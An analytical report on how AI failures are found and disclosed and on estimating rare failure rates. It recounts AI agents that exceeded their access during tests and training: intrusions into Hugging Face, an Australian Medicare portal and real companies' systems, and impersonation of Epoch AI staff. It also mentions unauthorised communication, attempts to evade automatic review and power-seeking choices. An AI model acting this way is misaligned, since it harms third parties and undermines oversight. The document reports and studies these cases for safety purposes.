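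After the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitoring software, then searched its existing training records with it. It found that severe cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings missed in May and June.

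### What other searches found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Staff began it on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, when they saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day they had found three previously unnoticed incidents, the earliest dating from April.

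The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed them. But the evidence in those transcripts was plain. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it had entered was real. Anthropic accepts that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly and monitored the tests as they ran.

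Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have learned of them without Anthropic's review. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September.

Irregular had also been testing Google's model Gemini, which entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. Irregular told Google about this at the end of July, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Anthropic had alerted Irregular to its own cases only days earlier, so the same investigation probably uncovered both. Google said it detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed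 three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities. The public did not learn of the incidents until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* contacted Google. Google's explanation was that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time after recognising a real company. Google compared the incidents to "bug bounty" work, in which researchers find security weaknesses and report them to the owner.

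This is a fair argument about how serious the incidents were, but a weaker one for not disclosing them, because a supposedly sealed test had been open to the internet and other companies that run such tests could have learned from that. The silence also distorted comparisons between developers. Google had been one of the few AI companies without a disclosed lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). For about seven weeks, anyone who compared companies by their public incidents would have wrongly counted Google's record as clean.

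### The Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented long delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the model had trouble getting the information and entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website. The site holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records.

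According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. This was 54 days after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review covered "billions" of runs, which partly explains how long it took. The review also found unauthorised activity involving three other Australian government bodies.

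OpenAI then waited another 30 days before it told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI sent the notice to an email address meant for security tips from the public, where the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November show that the notice took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

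Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the incident on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. Four days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the access and for its response.

The first notice was also incomplete. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that by the time of the apology, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. It is therefore sensible to do some checking before sending a notice, but the affected organisation doesn't know that it has a weakness to repair until the warning arrives. A developer can send a provisional warning and correct it later. Anthropic warned the organisations it could reach within three days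 of finding its cases.

### Disclosures up to December 2026

These cases are only part of what OpenAI found. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had told investigators it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The allegations are untested in court, and the figure does not mean 80 successful intrusions.

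If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, no more than about a third of the incidents were public. All of them had already been detected, attributed and recorded, so this would be a rare estimate of how often such incidents are disclosed. Inc. Russia adds that, according to the attorney general's office, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations and most of the episodes had not been public before. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that every large developer faces such risks.

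The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company detected this one within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for two hours before anyone intervened.

In October, during an outside group's evaluation, agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. The public account, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, comes from Epoch AI itself. Because Epoch AI studies AI systems, it is more likely than most organisations to recognise a visit from an agent.

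### What a handful of cases can show

The six cases show that long delays happen, even at companies with complete records of what their models did. They do not show how long a typical failure stays hidden, because the table below includes only cases that somebody has discovered and made public. It omits undiscovered cases, which include the longest delays.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose developers discover half of all failures after one month and the other half after 24 months. Someone who looks at failures that began within the past year will find only those discovered after one month and conclude that discovery takes one month on average, when the true average is 12.5 months.

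Three of the four agent cases also came to light because of the first, which was discovered when Hugging Face noticed an intruder and OpenAI investigated an alert. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular contacted Google. OpenAI found the Medicare case in the review that followed the first incident. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing and OpenAI had dismissed the alert of 19 July as it had dismissed the one in June, the other three cases might still be unknown.

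Users could see that something was wrong in both of the public cases, and in the other four the agents left traces on somebody else's computers. None of the six cases resembles a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to people who write in a certain dialect. That kind of failure neither alarms a user nor sets off a security alert, so its absence here is little evidence that it is rare.

| Case and setting | Began | Who noticed first | Discovery delay | Disclosure delay | Could an ordinary user have seen it? |
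|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, public use | 24 April 2025 | Some testers sensed a problem before release; users complained afterwards | About 3 days | Days; users were already discussing it | Yes, at least the flattery |
| Claude faults, public use | 5 August 2025 | Users | About 3 weeks until Anthropic investigated | About 2 weeks | Yes, but not the cause |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, training and internal tests | First sign 12 May 2026; main intrusion 11 July | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the intrusion | 69 days from the first sign, 9 from the intrusion | 1 day for OpenAI's role | No |
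| Anthropic's three organisations, tests with an outside partner | April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Up to about 3 months | 6 days | No |
| Google's Gemini, test by an outside partner | May 2026 | Irregular, by press accounts; Google says it detected the incidents in July | About 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks | No |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal, internal training and evaluation | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | 54 days | 44 days | No |

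## What incident databases record and what they miss

Researchers and officials use public incident databases, which hold thousands of cases, to learn which harms are common and which are growing. To judge either, they need to know how events get into a database, and the two best-known databases collect them in very different ways.

### How the two databases work

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Human editors review each submission and group reports of the same event into one incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors. Some contributors actively look for incidents by setting up keyword alerts or following foreign news with translation software.

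A few people submit most of the incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined a May 2024 copy of the database, which held 657 incidents. Seven names in the submitter field accounted for 70% of them, though one was "Anonymous" and may stand for many people. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report that the most active submitters are mostly current or former editors of the database.

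The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically. A news service supplies groups of articles that seem to cover the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. In mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event published more than four days apart may become separate entries. For example, the monitor may count three incidents if a man dies after long conversations with a chatbot, his family sues eight months later, and the company settles the following year.

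The monitor also picks up articles that are not about a specific event, such as a feature on the dangers of chatbots for teenagers. It misses any failure that the news service does not cover or that a language model wrongly marks as unrelated.

The AI Incident Database misses an event if no contributor comes across a report of it. Its editors sometimes combine closely related events under one title, so a single entry can cover hundreds of cases. A death could also count twice, once in its own entry and once in an entry about a wider pattern.

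Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tried to clean up these records. They combined both databases with the AIAAIC archive as of September 2026, discarded monitor entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and used a language model to identify which remaining records described the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. Because a wrong merger would erase an incident, they instructed the model to keep records separate when it was unsure whether they matched, so some duplicates probably remain.

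The choice of database can change which incidents a study covers. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues collected, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The monitor is about six times as large as the database, but it supplied 24 times as many of these cases. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers credited events that appeared in both. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study of generative AI because it selects events automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

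### What a count mixes together

Even a database with no duplicates would be hard to interpret, because the number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose people use a chatbot three times as much as last year, it causes half as much harm per use, and journalists are twice as likely to report the harm. The number of recorded incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), although each use is safer.

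Incident counts can rise sharply in one year just because AI models are used more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced models grew by more than 300% in 2025. Spending is only a rough guide to use, but if use grew as fast, incidents could have quadrupled without any model getting worse.

Crash rates can be estimated for self-driving cars because American manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes and the industry publishes estimates of the miles its cars have driven. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crash reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the distance rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The number of reports nearly doubled, but the rate fell from more than nine per million miles to fewer than six. For chatbots, there is no duty to report bad answers of this kind and no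 public count of the relevant conversations.

### Estimating bad answers about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to use partial sources to estimate how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

The first step was to estimate how many Americans used chatbots each week. The estimate started from ChatGPT's published weekly user figures, assumed that 18% of those users were American, and scaled the result up to include other chatbots using each company's share of web traffic. Months without a figure were filled in by drawing a straight line between the months that had one. This gave about 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

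Next, they applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users a week to every company's chatbot in both years. They counted one conversation a week for each such user and added up the weeks for each year's total.

They used OpenAI's tests of its successive default models to set the share of bad answers at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. OpenAI had reported some results only as charts or relative changes, and none for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is partly a guess. They then multiplied the number of conversations each month by that month's share.

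The researchers also used a language model to search both databases for matching entries, and then looked through the matches themselves.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| OECD monitor, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| OECD monitor, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
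| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated bad answers | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated bad answers per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Half of the AI Incident Database's entries for 2025 were not about a particular person. Three described safety tests in which a chatbot gave bad answers, and three were about wider patterns, including a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The 77 entries in the OECD monitor covered three separate cases.

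A reader of the raw entries would conclude that the problem had grown between six and ten times worse. According to the estimates, bad answers became less than twice as common in total, and each conversation became safer. The change in harm per use is the growth in bad answers divided by the growth in conversations:

(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.56

This is a fall of about 44%. The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. But 3/1.7 is about 1.8, which would mean that chatbots had become almost twice as harmful per conversation. This appears to be only a typo, since the paper's stated result and conclusion both fit the correct division.

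### How far to trust the estimate

Mengesha and colleagues allowed for each harm figure to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. If the four errors are independent, the 95% range for the change in harm per use runs from a fall of about 82% to a rise of about 70%. In their own classification, the researchers give a weight of 58.6% to growing use with falling harm per use and 9.8% to growing use with rising harm per use, and leave 31.6% unclassified.

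The errors in the two totals are linked, because the researchers calculated the number of bad answers from the number of conversations. If they overestimated the number of American users by half, both totals are too high by half and the rate stays the same. The fall in harm per use comes entirely from OpenAI's test results. It may not be real if those tests don't reflect ordinary conversations, or if other companies' chatbots improved more slowly.

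The second condition matters more each year, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If other companies' chatbots handled 35% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still gave bad answers in 60% of them, the overall share of bad answers for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%, a much smaller improvement on 2024.

Yearly totals also don't show when the change happened. Under the researchers' assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 bad answers a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, even though the number of users grew sevenfold. The total for 2025 was higher only because OpenAI's better models came out in the second half of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

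The estimate could not plausibly be wrong by enough to explain the gap between millions of bad answers and a dozen database entries. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots became safer, and it provides very little evidence of how much safer.

### Which events the databases favour

Both databases draw mainly on news reports, largely in English. In the copy of the AI Incident Database that Agarwal and Nene examined, the sources with the most reports were British and American outlets such as *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. In AIAAIC, 46.9% of incidents concerned only the United States and 2.3% concerned only India. Americans were early and heavy users of AI, which explains some of the difference, but India has more than a sixth of the world's population.

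Large companies also dominate the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of those incidents. The sample leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which appeared in more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. Products with billions of users will produce more incidents than a small firm's hiring software, but journalists are also more likely to write about Google than about a firm nobody has heard of. The counts alone are not enough to tell how much each explanation contributes.

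The bias towards sudden events, which Li and colleagues traced to the way databases define an incident, is harder to measure. Only about 17% of the 1,901 incidents arose in wider systems such as labour markets or the supply of news, while 58% arose directly from what an AI system produced or did. These figures are consistent with a bias but don't prove one, because nobody knows how many slow harms are missing from the database. The case for the bias therefore rests mainly on the argument about definitions.

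Press attention varies greatly between incidents. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in the AI Incident Database. They also found that the public reaction depended on who had built the system and who was hurt, and that some incidents that might have caused an outcry caused none. Official accounts do little to correct this imbalance, because only 5.8% of new incidents have received a response from a developer or deployer since the editors began looking for them in 2023.

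The number of recorded incidents also changes as public attention shifts between subjects. Several deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots made news between 2024 and 2026, and lawsuits followed. After such stories, a family that finds worrying messages on a relative's phone is more likely to suspect the chatbot, and a reporter is more likely to take the family's call, so recorded cases can increase even if actual cases do not.

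### Comparing trends instead of totals

A biased database can still show how the number of cases changes over time, even if its totals are unreliable. If it records one case in 10,000 every year, a doubling of its entries means that the cases have doubled too. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for their own method, provided that the biases and the way of measuring stay the same.

Their self-harm figures offer a rough test of that condition. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, while the estimated number of bad answers rose by a factor of 1.67. If both figures are right, a bad answer must have become 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry (6 ÷ 1.67). For the OECD monitor, the factor is almost six, though duplicates inflate it. When only individual cases are counted, it is 1.8 in both databases. With one or two cases in the first year, chance alone could explain that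 increase, so these counts do not show that reporting changed. The raw entries, which most people would look up, clearly do not follow the estimated trend.

This check was possible only because someone had already estimated the number of bad answers independently. Researchers need such an estimate to tell whether the database's bias is stable, but if the estimate is good, they hardly need the database to measure the trend.

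Articles about an incident can appear months or years after it, so the most recent period always seems to have fewer incidents than it will later. The researchers' software waits three months before it counts a period, which is long enough to include a quick news story but not a lawsuit filed two years after a death.

A single database can show different trends depending on whether one counts entries or the arrests they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition and found six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024. The 2022 entries described six arrests, but the 2024 entries might have covered from 15 to 71. A separate list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union had two documented cases in each year. The researchers declined to say whether the problem was growing.

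### Counting the overlap between two lists

*Capture-recapture* is a method for estimating a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, which makes 500 fish in the lake. In general,

estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ number of cases on both lists

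Epidemiologists use the same formula with sources such as hospital records and prescriptions to estimate how many people have a disease. Researchers could try the same for AI failures, since there are several incident databases.

The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other, and that every case has a similar chance of being found. Databases that depend on the same newspapers violate both assumptions. Suppose 1,000 failures occur and journalists report 100 of them. Two databases each independently record 60 of those 100, and 36 cases appear in both. The formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, which is the number of failures in the news and leaves out the other 900.

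The estimate gets worse if both databases are more likely to include prominent cases. If each has a 90% chance of including the 50 most prominent cases and a 30% chance of including the other 50, the lists still have 60 entries each, but about 45 are now on both. The estimate falls to 80, fewer than the 100 cases that appeared in the news.

Missed matches push the estimate up instead. If the researcher recognises only 24 of the 36 shared cases, the formula gives 150. A rule that keeps records separate when a match is doubtful, like the one Allmendinger and colleagues used, is a cautious choice for building a list of incidents, but it would make a capture-recapture estimate too high.

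The self-harm cases for 2025 show how little the method could achieve here. The AI Incident Database had six individual cases and the OECD monitor had three. If at least one case was in both, the estimated total would be at most 18 (6 × 3 ÷ 1). That may be a fair estimate of the cases serious enough for a news story, but it doesn't cover the millions of conversations that nobody reported.

A useful second list would have to come from a source other than the news. Company filings are one possible source, but companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents to the SEC. Insurance claims may be more promising. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their customers' private records. Claims would still leave out people who never realised they had lost anything.

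### Underreporting in medicine

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured how much goes unreported. Doctors in many countries can tell a regulator when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared these reports with a fuller count of the reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

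This rate does not transfer to AI failures, partly because incident databases and estimates of bad answers count different things. Most bad answers do not lead to a death or a lawsuit. If 94% of AI failures also went unreported, the true number would be about 17 times the recorded one, and the two self-harm cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024 would become 33, whereas Mengesha and colleagues estimated 2.4 million bad answers.

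Doctors are also better placed to report drug reactions than chatbot users are to report bad answers. A doctor has medical training, knows which drug the patient took and can send a form to an official body. A chatbot user may not recognise a bad answer, and incident databases usually record one only after a journalist has written about it. Even within medicine, the under-reporting rate varies too much to be treated as a constant. Where 82% of reactions go unreported, the true number is between five and six times the reported number, and where 98% go unreported, it is 50 times.

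Mengesha and colleagues used a reporting rate from older surveys to estimate how many people fall victim to investment scams that use faked video or voices. The surveys, from 2005 to 2017, suggested that only 4.8% of American victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, about 42,000 complaints in 2024 imply roughly 850,000 victims. This estimate gives an idea of the scale, but it cannot show whether reporting has changed, because it multiplies every year's complaints by the same number. They judged that both the harm and people's exposure to these scams were probably rising, but could not tell which was rising faster.

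Drug-safety researchers could measure underreporting because they could find adverse reactions without relying on reports, for example by following a group of patients closely or going through their medical records. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to examine a random sample of its conversations and count how many of the failures had reached a regulator, a newspaper or a database. Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the chatbots for tracking self-harm, which they consider too private and too thinly spread for incident reports to capture.

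## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Checking a random sample of conversations would reveal failures that nobody reports, but a sample small enough to check can easily miss a rare failure, just as a pre-release test can. Finding no cases of a failure still puts an upper limit on how common it is.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *m* independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)^m. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with a clean test, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

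(1 − p)^m = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/m

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. A service with ten million conversations a day could have 30,000 failures a day and still be consistent with the test result.

A one-in-a-million failure, which would occur about ten times a day, has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in those trials. The developer would need about three million clean trials to lower the upper bound to one in a million, and a person or a program would have to check every answer. The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so a thousand correct answers to exam questions put no limit on how often a model gives bad medical advice.

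*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example in which a test that finds no failures is almost useless. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small, freely available model, to write safer code for comparing secrets such as access tokens. Unsafe code takes longer for some guesses than for others, and an attacker can learn about the secret from the difference. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and retrained models typically produce no unsafe code. The upper bound on the rate of unsafe code is then 0.15% for both, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that it had.

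Developers publish failure rates of zero. For example, Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get round an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. Readers need the number of samples to work out how high the true rate could still be.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a failure rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always causes the failure, or that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. A tester has to try a great many different prompts to find the first kind of failure, but can find the second kind just as well by repeating a few.

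*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single sampled response to a particular prompt shows a given behaviour. The prevalence of a failure is its average elicitation probability across all the prompts users send.

Many prompts that look safe have a low but nonzero elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the 313. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to almost 18%. A test that takes one answer per prompt would miss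 nearly all of these failures.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet happened. They distinguish three measures of risk for a model that will receive *n* prompts.

The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* prompts. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once:

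1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

These three measures can give very different impressions of the same model. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.00003, the worst-query risk is only 0.00003 and no prompt comes near the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 95%. The aggregate risk is probably the most relevant for instructions on making a weapon, because one answer may be enough to do harm.

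All three depend heavily on the few riskiest prompts, and a small test is unlikely to include the riskiest prompts that a large service will receive. The researchers therefore estimate how quickly the risk rises as the number of prompts grows. They first measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score increases with *p*, but it spreads out the very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. The researchers then take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top score marks the riskiest 1 in 1,000 and the tenth marks the riskiest 1 in 100. They fit a straight line through the ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the prompt's rarity on the other:

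log(1/n) = aψ + b

Finally, they extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−3, the riskiest has one of 10^−2, and the prompts ranked between them fall on the line joining them. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 shrinks the exponent from 3 to 2, or by a third. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value. The forecast is about 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and 10^−0.89, or 13%, for the worst of 100,000. A developer that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably have seen no failures.

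*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line is nearly straight at the extreme end. Jones and colleagues give some reasons why elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel distribution but do not prove that they do, so the case for the method depends on how well it works in practice.

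The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each subject. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the true values. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

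Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

However, the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 1,000. The method uses only ten prompts from each test, so one unusual prompt can change the slope of the line.

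To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous fact, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller check, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 complete answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. These forecasts were more accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers also did well at forecasting how often different standing instructions would lead Claude to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option, though only in multiple-choice questions.

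In all of these experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, but real users change their behaviour when a new model appears, and attackers adapt to its defences. Results from Angell and colleagues suggest that such changes could matter a lot. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without changing the meaning, and the estimated elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was less than one in a million, but for the worst rewording it was 19%. A forecast based on the phrasing in a developer's test set could therefore be badly wrong for users who phrase things differently.

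### Making the failure common

Both the forecast and any estimate of prevalence need elicitation probabilities, and small ones take many attempts to measure. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will produce no harmful answers 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, an old statistical technique. They make an altered copy of the model in which the behaviour is common, collect answers from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. The correction is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. If the original would write answer *x* with probability *P(x)* and the copy with probability *Q(x)*, each bad answer from the copy counts as *P(x)/Q(x)* of a failure. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples:

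estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the bad answers among *k* samples

Suppose the original model writes a particular bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered copy writes it once in five. The copy is 2,000 times as likely to write it, so each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. In 500 samples from the copy, the bad answer appears about 100 times, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which is the original model's probability of writing the bad answer, even though all the samples came from the copy.

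To make the copy, the researchers record the model's internal activity on safe examples and on unsafe ones, then add the average difference to the model's activity as it writes. This pushes it towards unsafe answers. Pushing too hard would produce bad answers that the original model would almost never give, so they also blend the copy with the original or switch back to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings on a small part of the test set.

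This method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions. The 10,000 direct samples per prompt used to check the estimates are too few to confirm much smaller probabilities, including the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4.

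They then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the worst case among new questions would be harder.

Importance sampling fails when the altered copy misbehaves differently from the original. Suppose the original produces two kinds of bad answer, each with probability one in 20,000, and the copy produces only one of them. The estimate will be half the true value, and the samples will not reveal the error. If the copy produces the other kind very rarely, a single appearance gets so much weight that the estimate is far too high.

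### Methods from the autumn of 2026

Several groups have since tried to make such estimates cheaper, extend them to rarer failures, or do without access to the model's internals.

Reichherzer and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word before and after safety training. They then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction to the training, past those of the original model, until the failure is common. In the unsafe code example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at the size of shift they chose. From the word probabilities in those failures, they calculate how fast the failure rate changes with the size of the shift, then extrapolate to estimate the failure rates of the original and retrained models.

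This extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. The researchers concede that extending such a line so far would normally be "considered reckless", and that its success in their first example was partly luck. They then tried the method on 41 failure rates they had counted directly, some as low as a few in 100,000. The estimate was within a factor of three for 37 of them.

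They also applied importance sampling to the same answers. It did well on short pieces of code, where each failure took one form, but was sometimes far off on longer code that could fail in several ways. In one task, none of the original model's failures appeared among the altered model's samples, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 1/77 of the true rate. The extrapolation was 31% too high on that task, but it was about an eighth of the true rate in another case and about five times the true rate in a third. An auditor would not know in advance how accurate the estimate was, because checking it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

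Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the failure and used it to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. After training on 38,400 samples, each new estimate for the rarest events needed only 128 more, and 95% of these estimates were typically accurate to within a factor of about 15. They report that for events rarer than one in ten million, the method took over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, including training.

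However, the tests mostly used events whose true probability could be calculated, such as whether a particular word or part of a word appears in a short passage. Checking the estimates by direct sampling would take too long, since measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% requires about 100 billion passages. When the event required three words, the savings in computing fell to a factor of 35 at most, and for a fairly common combination the method used about 60 times more computing than direct sampling. The tests also used small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. For training, the method needs a mathematical measure of how close an answer is to the failure, which is easy to write for a word but much harder for subtly bad legal advice.

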